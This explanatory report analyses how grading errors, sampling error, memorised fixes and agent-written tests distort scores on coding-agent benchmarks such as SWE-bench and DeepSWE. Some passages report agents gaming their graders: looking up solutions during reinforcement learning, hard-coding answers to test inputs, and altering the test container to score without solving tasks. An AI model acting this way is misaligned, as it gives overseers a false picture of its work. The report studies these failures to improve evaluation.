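False acceptances raise an agent's score and false rejections lower it, so an estimate of only one of these errors can't show whether the score is too high or too low. A short formula combines them. Let *q* be the share of tasks for which an agent writes a correct patch, *a* the share of its wrong patches that pass the tests, and *b* the share of its correct patches that fail. The expected score is:

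```
score = q(1 − b) + (1 − q)a
```

Suppose *q* is 60%, *a* is 20% and *b* is 10%. Out of 100 patches, 60 are correct, and 54 of those pass. The other 40 are wrong, but 8 of them pass. The score is 62%, close to the true 60%, even though the tests gave the wrong result for 14 patches.

The same formula can be rearranged:

```
score = a + q(1 − a − b)
```

An agent that never writes a correct patch still scores *a*, or 20% in this example, and a perfect agent scores 1 − *b*, or 90%. Two agents whose true success rates are 10 points apart score only 7 points apart, because 1 − *a* − *b* is 0.7. The score is higher than the true success rate when *q* is below *a*/(*a* + *b*), which is 67% here, and lower when *q* is above it. Anyone who knows *a* and *b* can solve the formula for *q*, as epidemiologists do to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test.

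### Stronger models write wrong patches that are harder to catch

Studies of wrong patches usually don't report *a*. SWE-ABS, for example, rejected 19.8% of the patches that had passed, but *a* is a share of all wrong patches, including those that failed.

The difference is large for a strong agent. TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code scored 78.8% on the original tests and 62.2% on SWE-ABS. If SWE-ABS judged every patch correctly and the original tests rejected no correct ones, TRAE's patches were wrong on 37.8% of the tasks, and the original tests passed wrong patches on 16.6% of the tasks. So *a*, the share of wrong patches that the original tests accepted, was 44%, although only 21% of TRAE's passing patches were wrong.

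Yu, Cao and colleagues also regraded 29 models that had all used mini-SWE-agent, a simple command-line agent. The last two columns below are calculated from their scores under the same assumptions.

| Model | Original tests | SWE-ABS | Wrong patches as a share of passing ones | Passing patches as a share of wrong ones (*a*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude 4.5 Opus** | 74.4% | 58.0% | 22% | 39% |
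| **GPT-5 mini** | 59.8% | 44.6% | 25% | 27% |
| **GPT-5 nano** | 34.8% | 22.8% | 34% | 16% |
| **GPT-4o** | 23.2% | 16.8% | 28% | 8% |
| **Llama 4 Scout** | 8.0% | 5.6% | 30% | 3% |

So *a* depends on the model as well as the tests. Most of a weak model's wrong patches are probably so far off that any test would catch them, while a strong model's often handle the main case and miss a rarer one.

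Grading errors shrink the gaps between models only when their error rates are similar. Claude 4.5 Opus leads Llama 4 Scout by 66 points on the original tests but by 52 on SWE-ABS, so the errors widened the gap between these two.

If all agents had the same error rates, their order could not change as long as *a* and *b* added up to less than 100%. Yet all of the top 30 agents on Verified changed places under SWE-ABS. Sonar's agent rose from eighth to second, and an earlier version of TRAE dropped from seventh to 18th. Scores fell by 10.6 to 18.4 points.

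Part of this reshuffle may be luck. The 30 agents started within 8.4 points of one another, so a small difference in how far their scores fell could move an agent many places. If every passing patch had the same one-in-five chance of rejection, the falls in score would still have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, compared with the actual 2.0.

Errors also cluster by task. SWE-ABS rejected at least one passing patch in 35 of the 44 Sphinx tasks in Verified, but in only 9 of the 32 from scikit-learn. Running an agent many times does not average out such errors, because a faulty test can give the same wrong result every time.

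### Datacurve's audit of SWE-bench Pro

Estimating *a* and *b* together requires an independent verdict on both passing and failing patches. Datacurve, a startup, tried this with SWE-bench Pro in May 2026. It drew 30 tasks at random and had ten model configurations attempt each task three times, for 900 attempts in total. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem.

VentureBeat reports that Pro's tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, and that about 32% of the verdicts were wrong overall. The first two figures add up to 32.5%, so they must be shares of all attempts, which means about 77 false acceptances and 216 false rejections among the 900. If they were *a* and *b*, as the wording suggests, the overall error rate would be a weighted average of the two and couldn't exceed 24%.

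To get *a* and *b* from these counts, we also need the number of attempts that passed. Suppose half did, which is plausible for models that scored about 39% or higher on Pro. Then 450 attempts passed, of which about 373 were correct. Adding the 216 false rejections brings the number of correct patches to about 590.

| | Shares of all attempts | Misread as *a* and *b* |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong patches that pass (*a*)** | 25% | 8.5% |
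| **Correct patches that fail (*b*)** | 37% | 24% |
| **True success rate behind a score of 50%** | 66% | 61% |
| **Gap in scores for a true gap of 10 points** | 3.9 points | 6.8 points |

The misreading barely affects the estimated success rate, but it makes the tests look much better at telling agents apart than the audit found them to be.

The audit warrants caution, partly because Datacurve has a commercial interest in the result. It published the audit to launch a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, whose tests it wrote specifically for that benchmark. Datacurve did release its tasks and the records of the attempts, so others can check them. The same judge disagreed with DeepSWE's tests in only 1.4% of attempts, which suggests that it doesn't make errors at random. The judge could still accept too many incorrect patches on Pro, where a patch may look right to a reader but fail the tests for a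 good reason.

Thirty tasks is also a small sample. If an unfair test rejects every attempt at its task, 24% of attempts is about seven tasks, and the margin of error is around 15 percentage points either way. With 900 independent attempts, it would be under three points.

The 24% also looks high compared with OpenAI's audit, whose two reviews found tests that might reject correct patches in 23% to 25% of Pro's tasks. Those tasks could account for false rejections in 24% of all attempts only if nearly every attempt at them was correct and still failed. Either Datacurve drew an unlucky sample, its judge accepted incorrect patches, or OpenAI missed many such tasks.

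In Datacurve's own comparison of the two benchmarks, the same models' scores span about 30 points on Pro and 70 on DeepSWE. Errors as large as those in the middle column of the table would shrink a 70-point range to 27, so they could explain most of the difference. They can't fully explain the scores of Claude Haiku 4.5, which gets 39% on Pro and zero on DeepSWE. With *a* at 25%, a model that solved nothing would get 25% on Pro, so Haiku must be solving some of Pro's tasks, which means that DeepSWE's tasks are harder as well as better graded.

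### Sampling error

Even a perfect grader would leave some uncertainty, because a benchmark contains a limited number of tasks. Suppose an agent would solve 80% of all tasks of a certain kind, and the benchmark is a random selection of 500 of them. The standard error of its score is:

```
√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018
```

The standard error is 1.8 percentage points, so about 95% of such selections would give a score within 3.5 points of the true rate. Deng and colleagues print such margins beside the scores on their SWE-bench Pro leaderboard, which uses 730 problems. A score of 80% there would have a margin of 2.9 points.

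When two agents attempt the same tasks, only the tasks that one solved and the other failed help show which is better. TRAE led live-SWE-agent on Verified by 1.4 points, or seven tasks. Suppose TRAE solved 30 tasks that live-SWE-agent failed, and live-SWE-agent solved 23 that TRAE failed. If the agents were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still happen about four times in ten.

These calculations treat the tasks as a random sample, but 231 of the 500 tasks in Verified come from Django. The margin of error for a claim about software in general must be wider, though the number of tasks isn't enough to calculate it.

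### Retrying until a patch passes

A faulty grader distorts scores more when it is used to choose among several attempts. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of writing a correct patch on each attempt, and the tests accept all of its correct patches and 10% of its wrong ones. The agent retries until a patch passes, then submits that patch.

| Attempts allowed | Chance that some patch passes | Chance that the submitted patch is correct |
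|---|---|---|
| **1** | 28% | 20% |
| **5** | 81% | 58% |
| **10** | 96% | 69% |
| **No limit** | 100% | 71% |

The apparent success rate approaches 100%, but the true rate can't exceed 71%, the share of passing patches that are correct. With perfect tests, both would approach 100%.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) make this argument in *Inference Scaling fLaws* and test it on HumanEval and MBPP. Programs that passed the tests were more often wrong when they came from weaker models, so no number of retries could bring a weak model up to the accuracy that a sufficiently strong one reached in a single attempt. They also found that the best number of attempts could be below ten if a wrong program is worse than no answer.

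The figures fit this pattern fairly well. SWE-ABS rejected 22% of the passing patches from Claude 4.5 Opus and 28% to 34% of those from the three weakest models in the table.

An agent on SWE-bench can't retry against the hidden tests, but some results count a task as solved if any of several attempts passes, and those results contain the same error. An agent that writes several patches and keeps one that passes its own tests has a similar problem, except that the faulty grader is its own tests.

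### When a model remembers the fix

The formula also assumes that an agent works out its patch from the issue and the code. But the projects in SWE-bench are public, and companies train models on public code, so a model's training data may include the fix, a problem researchers call contamination.

OpenAI first noticed memorisation in its own models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that the company had identified as almost impossible. One was django-14725, which involves adding a way for people to edit existing records through a set of web forms without creating new ones. The hidden tests switch this on with an option called `edit_only`, a name the issue doesn't require. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 wrote that there was such an option, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and noted that the code was a development version of Django 4.1.

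An agent that doesn't remember the name could write a good option, call it `allow_new=False`, and fail. On this task, *b* is close to 100% for most agents and close to zero for one that remembers the name. Contamination can therefore raise a model's score even if the model could have written the feature without it.

Suppose a fifth of a benchmark's tasks are unfair because their tests require a name the task description doesn't give. Two agents each write good patches for 75% of the fair tasks and 75% of the unfair ones. The first agent has memorised no fixes, so it fails all the unfair tasks and scores 60%. The second has memorised the required name for half of the unfair tasks and scores 67.5%. The 7.5-point gap comes from memorisation, since both agents are equally good at programming.

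This distortion should grow as models improve. Once most agents can solve the fair tasks, many of the tasks left unsolved will have unfair tests, and having memorised the fix is one of the few things that help with those. OpenAI similarly argued that higher scores on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training.

Solving the 31 tasks does not prove that GPT-5.2 relied on memory for all of them. It may have guessed some of the details, and OpenAI published the model's reasoning for only one task.

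### Probing models for remembered fixes

To see whether other models had memorised the same details, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task in Verified, GPT-5 received the issue, the gold patch and the tests, and had 15 turns to draw out what the model had memorised. It could change its approach after each answer. One AI judge rated how much the model's answers revealed. In the cases with the strongest evidence, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away.

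All three models reproduced details of some fixes. Gemini 3 Flash, given only the task identifier django-11099, produced the corrected pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled word for word four lines of code that developers had removed from Astropy, along with the comment above them.

A model can apparently remember the details of a fix and still get the fix wrong. GPT-5.2 received part of the description of django-11451, an issue about looking up a user in the database when no username is given. It returned the right condition, which stops the login if the username or password is missing. But it put the check before the lines that look for the username under another name, such as an email address, while the developers had put it after them. The recalled version would reject users who log in by email, although OpenAI says the model returned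 the exact gold patch.

These probes show that the models had been trained on some of the material, but OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model had memorised. A model may also recall details in response to a leading question without using them when it works on the task. It could have learned those details outside the benchmark, since Django's current source code contains the corrected username pattern and its release notes describe `edit_only`.

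Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) looked for contamination on a larger scale in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*. They gave models only the text of an issue, with no access to the repository, and asked which file contained the bug. The best accuracy was 76% on Verified but only 53% on tasks from projects outside SWE-bench. Models also reproduced functions more closely on SWE-bench tasks, where up to 35% of five-word sequences matched the original, compared with up to 18% on other benchmarks.

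A model that knows Django well could often guess the right file without remembering the issue. The 23-point difference therefore reflects both memory of the fixes and familiarity with famous projects. Either one makes a score on Verified a poor guide to how the model would do on a company's private code.

### Removing the remembered tasks

AI companies now screen their own results for memorised solutions. According to an online summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, the company had a Claude model estimate the probability that each patch came from memory. The model looked for code copied word for word and for distinctive comments, and made allowances for similarities that any competent programmer would produce. If the screen flagged a problem for any model, Anthropic removed that problem from every model's score. The company concluded that contamination did not explain Mythos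 Preview's gains.

This kind of screening should catch long copied passages better than single remembered names. A patch for django-14725 could be original except for the remembered name `edit_only`, which would be enough for it to pass the tests.

Anthropic reported a similar check for Claude Opus 4.7, whose lead over Opus 4.6 held after the company excluded the suspect problems. *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro scores* objects that Anthropic still published 64.3% as the model's score on Pro, without identifying those problems or giving the score without them. The objection seems right, because two models from one company may well remember many of the same fixes, and both scores could then be too high even if the lead held.

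OpenAI attached a warning about memorisation to GPT-5.5's score on SWE-bench Pro as well. Ganhotra (2026) proposes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that when a benchmark has a cleaner part, companies publish a second score on that part.

### How models scored 80.3% when about 30% of the tasks were broken

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the best score on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In the same post, it estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken. If agents couldn't pass broken tasks, the highest possible score would be about 70%. According to a table in R&D World (2026), Claude Mythos 5 scored 80.3% and Claude Fable 5 scored 80.0%.

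Part of the explanation is that "broken" includes tasks whose tests have poor coverage, which makes them easier to pass. Excluding tasks with poor coverage as their main fault, OpenAI's agent-assisted review found about 170 whose tests might reject correct patches, and its engineers' review found about 180. If no agent could pass those, the ceiling would be 75% to 77%, which is still too low.

The rest of the explanation must be that agents pass many of the tasks with unfair tests. Mythos 5's score of 80.3% means it passed 587 of the 731 tasks. Even if it passed every task outside the suspect group, it must also have passed at least 26 suspect tasks by the agent-assisted count, or 36 by the engineers' count. Scores have risen since then, and Morph's page on SWE-bench Pro lists Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, at 89.9%.

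| Benchmark and audit | Tasks that might reject a correct patch | Later score | Fewest of those tasks the model can have passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pro, agent-assisted review** | 170 | 89.9% | 96 |
| **Pro, engineers' review** | 180 | 89.9% | 106 |
| **Verified, OpenAI's audit** | 82 | 97.0% | 67 |

The last row uses Claude Opus 5's score on Vals AI's SWE-bench leaderboard in September 2026 and counts all 82 tasks in which OpenAI found a material fault. OpenAI had said these faults made the tasks extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or human, but Opus 5 passed at least four-fifths of them.

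Some of these passes may be good guesses, since a programmer who follows a project's conventions will often choose the same names and messages as the developers. The reviewers may also have called some tests unfair when nearly every programmer would make the choice those tests require. But guessing does not always work. No system solved the Vuls task until the instructions said to drop the ".app" extension.

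The other likely source of the missing details is memory, though the evidence for it is stronger on Verified. OpenAI's probes in February 2026 found much rarer and milder contamination on Pro than on Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete gold patch. But the models that scored 80% and above came later, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have since acknowledged signs of memorisation on Pro. Agents have also retrieved solutions left in a repository's history, and one model's score on Pro fell by 14 points when it had no access to that history or the internet, according to Hyrax's *63% of Top SWE-Bench Wins Were Lookups, Not Solves* (2026).

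Scores also depend on the software used to run the agent. The scores near 80% came from Anthropic's own software. On Scale AI's leaderboard, which standardises the software, the best result in June 2026 was 59.1%, from GPT-5.4, according to an earlier copy of Morph's page. That is below all of the ceilings, but it comes from a different model, so comparing it with the scores near 80% does not isolate the effect of the software.

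A score of 80.3% is therefore compatible with OpenAI's audit, but nobody has worked out how much of it came from good guesses and how much from memory. Researchers could separate the two by testing agents on tasks whose fixes were merged after the model's training ended. If the agent also had no access to the repository's later history or the internet, it could pass an unfair test on those tasks only by making the same choice as the developers.

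## Judging patches with tests written from the issue alone

An agent working on an issue nobody has fixed has no gold patch to compare with and no hidden tests to pass. The repository's existing tests can show that a patch broke something, but they seldom cover the reported bug. The agent therefore has to write its own test from the text of the issue. A test that makes the reported bug appear is called a reproduction test.

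For `parse_duration`, the issue gives one expected result, 45 for "45m". It also mentions missing minutes, but the agent has to infer that "2h" should give 120.

### Choosing among 40 patches

Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, describe an early system that depends on such tests. It takes GPT-4o through a fixed series of steps and has it write 40 patches and 40 candidate tests for each issue. Each test is a small program that prints "Issue reproduced" if the bug appears and "Issue resolved" if the code behaves properly. The system then chooses a patch:

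1. Run each test on the unfixed code and discard it unless it prints "Issue reproduced". Keep the test that occurs most often among the rest.
2. Run the repository's existing tests on every patch, except those that the model expects a good fix to change. Keep the patches with the fewest failures.
3. Run the reproduction test on these patches and keep the ones that print "Issue resolved". If there are none, ignore the test.
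4. Submit the patch that occurs most often among those left.

Agentless found a test that reproduced the bug for 213 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite. But only 94 of these tests printed "Issue resolved" when the researchers applied the gold patch, so more than half would have rejected the developers' own fix.

The tests were still useful. Submitting the most common patch solved 77 tasks, adding the existing tests raised this to 81, and adding the reproduction tests raised it to 96. This is partly because Agentless ignores a test that no patch passes, so a bad test does harm only if it rejects the good patches and accepts a wrong one. Perfect selection would have solved 126 tasks, so better tests could have improved the result considerably.

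*REAgent* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a newer method. On average, between 23% and 46% of its tests were correct when judged against the gold patches, compared with 13% for tests that a model wrote without special guidance. These imperfect tests also helped agents solve more issues.

A filter can also reject every patch, leaving nothing to submit. In 2024, *SWT-Bench* had SWE-agent write both fixes and tests, and kept a fix only if it passed all the tests. Of the fixes kept, 47.8% were correct, more than twice the share before filtering. But SWE-agent had solved 50 of the 276 issues, and the filter kept only 20% of those correct fixes, discarding about 40. Such a filter could save time for a developer who has to read every patch, but it would be a poor way to measure how many issues an agent can solve.

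In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained one model to write patches and another to write tests. With one patch per task, the first model solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified. With 26 patches per task, at least one was correct for 64.4% of the tasks. Using the tests to choose among the patches solved about 43%, and combining the tests with an AI judge that did not run the code raised this to 51%.

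### When a test and a patch share a misreading

Suppose a model thinks the `parse_duration` issue is only about missing hours. It fixes the function for "45m", then writes tests for "45m" and "5m". Both tests pass, but "2h" still crashes. The tests can't reveal the mistake because they are based on the same misreading as the patch. Wu and colleagues point out that hiding a test until the patch is finished doesn't solve this problem if the same model wrote both.

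*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) looks for this effect in 433 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The code agent OpenHands, running GPT-5 mini, wrote a fix and a test for each issue in the same session. In the table, a fix is right if it passed the benchmark's hidden tests, and a test is right if it failed on the old code and passed with the gold patch. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

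| | Right test | Wrong test |
|---|---|---|
| **Right fix** | 233 | 34 |
| **Wrong fix** | 80 | 86 |

Both the fix and the test were wrong in 86 tasks (19.9%), compared with the roughly 46 (10.6%) expected if the two kinds of error were independent. The paper concludes that the fix and the test often reflect the same misinterpretation of the issue.

Difficult or vague issues could also produce the same pattern, because they make both the fix and the test harder to write. *SWT-Bench* helps distinguish the explanations by comparing fixes and tests from separate attempts. SWE-agent reproduced 44 issues and fixed 50, but only seven issues were in both groups, about as many as would be expected by chance. This suggests that writing the fix and the test together contributes to the shared errors, although SWE-agent was using the much weaker GPT-4.

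### Revising a patch until it passes

Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, measured how often a patch passes generated tests but fails the benchmark's own. This is the 449-task experiment that Wu and colleagues describe. The tasks come from *TDD-Bench Verified* (2024), a benchmark for writing tests before the fix exists. Agentless generated the patches and another program generated the tests, both using the same language model.

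If a patch failed its generated test, the model could revise the patch or the test for up to 15 rounds.

| Model | Stage | Patches that passed the generated test | Of these, failed the withheld tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | Before revision | 229 | 50 (21.8%) |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | After revision | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
| **GPT-4o** | Before revision | 176 | 58 (33.0%) |
| **GPT-4o** | After revision | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

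After revision, eight more of Claude's patches passed both the generated and the withheld tests. But Claude had already solved one of those eight tasks before the revision, and the revisions broke two other correct patches. The net gain was five tasks out of the 220 whose patches Claude had tried to improve.

In django-12308, Django's administration pages displayed stored JSON data in Python's notation, with single quotation marks instead of double ones. The generated test checked one simple example. Claude's revised patch passed it by converting the data to JSON, but displayed a placeholder for an empty value if the conversion failed. The developers' test includes data that can't be converted, and passes only if the page still displays it in Python's notation. The issue doesn't mention this case, but hiding data that used to be visible is a poor way to handle it.

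When Claude could not see the generated test and was told only whether its patch passed it, 13 of the 18 patches that passed after revision still failed the withheld tests. Even when the model could see the developers' new tests, 13 of 223 patches passed them but broke older tests that should still have passed.

Some of the failures in the table may be false rejections, since the withheld tests in Verified can be unfair. But unfair tests can't explain the two correct patches that Claude broke while trying to satisfy its own tests.

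Agents that are free to decide whether to write tests don't seem to depend on them much. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied six models on SWE-bench Verified using mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of tasks and wrote new test files in only 2.4%, while Claude Opus 4.5 solved 74.4% and wrote them in 83.6%. Changing the instructions to encourage or discourage test files changed the number of tasks solved by each of four models by at most 13 out of 500, with no statistically significant difference.

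The files also contained more print statements than assertions. When a test only prints a value, the model has to judge from its own reading of the issue whether that value is right. The model is then the oracle, and the test file mainly shows what the program does.

### Recognising the bug and recognising a good fix

Researchers usually accept a reproduction test if it fails on the old code and passes with the gold patch. This shows that the test can distinguish those two versions of the program, but not that it will accept other good patches or reject bad ones.

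*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* illustrates the difference with sympy-21612, in which SymPy leaves out brackets when it prints certain fractions, changing their mathematical meaning. The gold patch corrects the check that decides when to add brackets. A wrong patch simplifies the expression before printing it, which avoids the user's example but leaves the faulty check in place. Three generated tests give different verdicts:

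| What the test checks | Old code | Gold patch | Wrong patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The exact output for two expressions** | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| **That the output differs from the faulty text** | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| **That the output is the simplified expression** | Fails | Fails | Passes |

To find out which tests help an agent, the researchers gave OpenHands tests that four systems had written in advance. One of the four was OpenHands itself, working only on tests. The researchers ran the tests that accepted the gold patch on deliberately faulty versions of that patch, then divided them into strict and lax halves. Lax tests accepted many faulty versions that the developers' test rejected. Strict tests raised the share of issues solved from 67.3% to 75.8%, while lax tests left it at 69.5%. Tests that rejected the gold patch lowered it from 44.5% to 40.9%.

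The comparison is partly circular. The developers' tests determine both which generated tests are strict and which fixes count as solved, so a strict test may help an agent partly by leading it towards the developers' choices. The finding that lax tests made no difference is still useful, because the usual check would have approved all of those tests.

### Hardening tests and fixes together

*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* introduces CoHarden, a method meant to make an agent's tests stricter without using the gold patch. The agent writes a test before it changes any code, so it can't fit that test to its own fix. It then writes a fix and improves both in up to five rounds.

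In each round, a language model makes up to 12 altered versions of the current fix, such as one that hides the symptom or handles only the input in the issue. CoHarden runs these versions against the new test and the one from the previous round. If more than a fifth of them pass the new test but fail the older one, the new test has become too lax. The agent then sees which versions passed the new test and tries again.

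With GPT-5 mini, CoHarden solved 69.4% of the 433 tasks. The same agent solved 61.4% when it wrote a fix and a test without this procedure, and 63.8% with five rounds of ordinary self-revision, so little of the gain came from extra attempts.

When the agent still wrote the test first but worked without the hardening rounds, 82.6% of its tests recognised the gold patch, compared with 78.9% for the full method. But it solved only 61.0% of the tasks, so hardening improved the fixes.

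The method still has no independent source of right answers. If the agent misreads the issue at the start, both the old test and the new one may contain the mistake, and comparing them won't reveal it. The paper suggests this may be why the gains level off after the third round.

### SWEPatchTest

*SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether generated tests can judge many different patches for the same issue. Its benchmark, released in October 2026, has 619 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers other programming languages. It includes 82,579 patches from a range of models and agents. The original benchmarks' tests accepted 27,749 of these patches, which count as correct, and rejected the other 54,830.

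An agent writes a set of tests for each issue, and the researchers run it on the old code, the gold patch and all the collected patches. Joint validation requires the tests to recognise the gold patch, accept every correct patch and reject every wrong one. The best result came from GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| **Failed on the old code and passed with the gold patch** | 59.29% of tasks |
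| **Correct patches accepted, average per task** | 50.20% |
| **Wrong patches rejected, average per task** | 88.57% |
| **Accepted every correct patch** | 28.59% of tasks |
| **Rejected every wrong patch** | 47.66% of tasks |
| **Joint validation** | 9.21% of tasks |

A set of tests fails joint validation if it misjudges a single patch, and an average task has about 45 correct patches and 89 wrong ones. The joint rate can therefore be as low as 9.21% even when the tests judge most patches correctly. Suppose a set of tests judged each patch correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors. It would judge ten patches without a mistake about 90% of the time, but 133 patches only 26% of the time. Real errors are not independent, because many wrong patches make the same mistake, but adding patches still can't raise the joint rate. The figure is useful for comparing agents on the same patches,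 but not as a general error rate.

Joint validation also depends on whether the original benchmarks judged the patches correctly, because one mislabelled patch can make a perfect set of tests fail. Lu and colleagues used an AI judge and manual checks to remove tasks whose official tests were too weak or too specific, but some doubtful labels remain.

One such task comes from Caddy, a web server that failed to start if a setting called `default_bind` listed several addresses. The official tests check the order of the addresses, but GPT-5.6 Sol's tests ignored it and accepted a patch labelled wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests also required an error if the setting was empty, and so rejected a patch labelled correct. The issue specifies neither the order nor the error, so requiring the error was unjustified, but requiring a particular order may be too.

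The averages are more informative than the joint rate for choosing patches. If half of an agent's patches were correct and the tests performed at GPT-5.6 Sol's average rates, roughly 80% of the patches that passed would be correct, but the tests would reject half of the correct patches. This estimate may be too optimistic for an agent judging its own work, because the patches in SWEPatchTest come from many models and so are less likely to share the test writer's misreading of the issue.

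### Tests as a training reward

AI developers also use tests to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the kinds of attempts that earn a reward more likely. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, explains that when the reward depends on passing tests, training reinforces wrong solutions that the tests accept and penalises correct ones that they reject.

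The Qwen Team takes its training tasks and their tests from pull requests, much as SWE-bench does. It used an AI judge to find unclear instructions and tests that didn't match the instructions. Training on the tasks that passed gave better results on SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, and similar results on Verified. Tasks that a model never solved were much more likely to be faulty, so keeping them because they looked difficult would waste training time.

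Better tests don't stop a model from looking up the answer. In 4.3% of the training attempts the team reviewed, the model retrieved material containing the solution. These attempts passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% overall, so the reward favoured this behaviour. The team then combined its task screening with monitoring of the model's actions during each attempt. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks solved by such shortcuts fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

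Rewarding a model based on tests it writes for itself would be riskier, because the model could raise its reward by writing easier tests. Jain and colleagues generated tests for training tasks that had none, but used the developers' change to check them. Each task needed tests that failed before the change and passed after it.

Lu and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model on examples of agents writing tests, which they selected in two ways. Selecting tests that accepted the gold patch gave a joint validation rate of 2.26%. A stricter selection, which used their collected patches to find tests that also classified the other patches well, gave 3.23% with the same amount of data. The model's average score on Verified was 67.5% without any test-writing examples, 69.5% with the simpler selection and 70.2% with the stricter one. The researchers did not check whether the difference between the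 two selections was statistically significant.

An agent that can see the tests can also exploit them without further training. *SpecBench* (2026) gives agents a description of a program and visible tests that check its features one at a time, then evaluates the result with hidden tests that combine those features. All the leading agents scored almost perfectly on the visible tests but lower on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. One agent, asked to write a compiler, produced 2,900 lines of code that recognised the test inputs and looked up stored answers.

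## Graders written for the benchmark by engineers

Developers write tests to confirm their own fix, and an agent's tests depend on its own reading of the issue. Some newer benchmarks avoid both problems by paying engineers to invent a change to a real codebase. The engineer writes the request, a reference solution and the grader together, knowing that the grader will be run on other people's code. Because the change has never been merged in public, a model can't have memorised the fix or look it up.

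### Testing only what a user of the code can observe

Datacurve, the startup that audited SWE-bench Pro, released DeepSWE on May 26, 2026. Its 113 tasks cover 91 repositories and five programming languages. Many task authors maintain or regularly contribute to the projects in their tasks, as Shi explains in Datacurve's conference talk *DeepSWE* (2026). *The DeepSWE Scenario Catalog* reports medians of 273 words per request, 612 added lines per reference solution and 38 new hidden tests per task. The median SWE-bench task has one fail-to-pass test.

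Datacurve's *DeepSWE* describes its graders as accepting any solution that behaves correctly, whatever its internal names and structure. The reference solution is for reviewers and is not used in grading. SWE-bench's test for pylint-4551, by contrast, rejects every patch without a function called `get_annotation`. A grader in DeepSWE's style would run pyreverse on the user's class and look for `a : String` in the diagram, which would work for any internal design.

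A behavioural test still has to call the code it tests. Shi's example is a function called `runHook`, which runs code that the programmer supplies. One test supplies code that finishes at once, another supplies code that takes a moment, and both check that the supplied code has run by the time `runHook` is done. Neither test mentions a helper function, but both need the name `runHook`. If the function doesn't exist yet, the request has to name it, which makes a small design decision for the agent. DeepSWE's requests still reveal less than SWE-bench Pro's, averaging 2,158 characters against more than 4,500, although Shi acknowledges that some of them hint at a method.

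### Running the reference solution through its own grader

In *Auditing DeepSWE*, posted on a personal website five days after the launch, Kim (2026) reported applying each reference solution and running the grader on it. This check needed no AI model, and all 113 tasks took less than an hour and cost less than a dollar.

On the first attempt, all 113 reference solutions failed. Kim suspected the setup, since 113 separate faults were unlikely, and found that the test machine lacked software the harness needed. After the fix, four reference solutions still failed, even when Kim reran each one alone. One was for a task from Prometheus, a monitoring system, and another was for a task from Narwhals, a Python library for tables. Kim did not determine the cause. The task could be faulty, a test could be flaky, or software the task depends on could have changed since Datacurve built the environment.

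Datacurve's June 2026 update, *DeepSWE v1.1*, is the closest thing to a response. It fixed problems with changed dependencies and removed flaky tests from some tasks. Kim's three possible explanations include both problems, but it is unclear whether the repairs covered the four tasks. Most scores moved by only a few points, but Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 28% to 37%.

The update also made cheating harder. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro without solving any task, because the agent or its patch could alter the container in which the tests ran. Datacurve now copies only the agent's committed edits into a fresh container and records the result of each required test by name, so a test that never ran shows up as missing.

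Zhang and colleagues repeated Kim's check in their own environment. Four reference solutions again failed to get full marks, and three more got different verdicts on different runs. The researchers attributed these seven cases to setup problems and excluded them. For each of the other 106 tasks, they removed one continuous block of edits at a time from the reference solution and graded what was left. In 36 tasks (34%), at least one of these incomplete patches got full marks.

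Some of the 36 may be harmless, because a removed block can consist of tidying that nobody requested. When the researchers removed single lines instead, solutions to 50 tasks still received full marks, but in at least 18 of these the missing line was a comment or documentation. Even so, Zhang and colleagues call DeepSWE's graders the strongest they examined. In Datacurve's own audit, an AI judge disagreed with the graders in only 1.4% of attempts. That is compatible with the removal results because an agent seldom leaves out exactly the part that a grader doesn't check.

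### Partial credit with caps and gates

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 tasks, released in November, that gives partial credit. The team works for Toptal, which runs a network of freelance specialists, and engineers from that network wrote the tasks. The tasks cover 87 projects in 11 languages. The median request is 148 words, but the median reference solution changes 471 lines.

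Before building anything, an author submits the request and a grading plan for approval. The request must say what is wanted without saying how to do it. Authors may make a task hard by relying on unwritten conventions that an agent can discover in the repository, but not on facts that appear nowhere in it.

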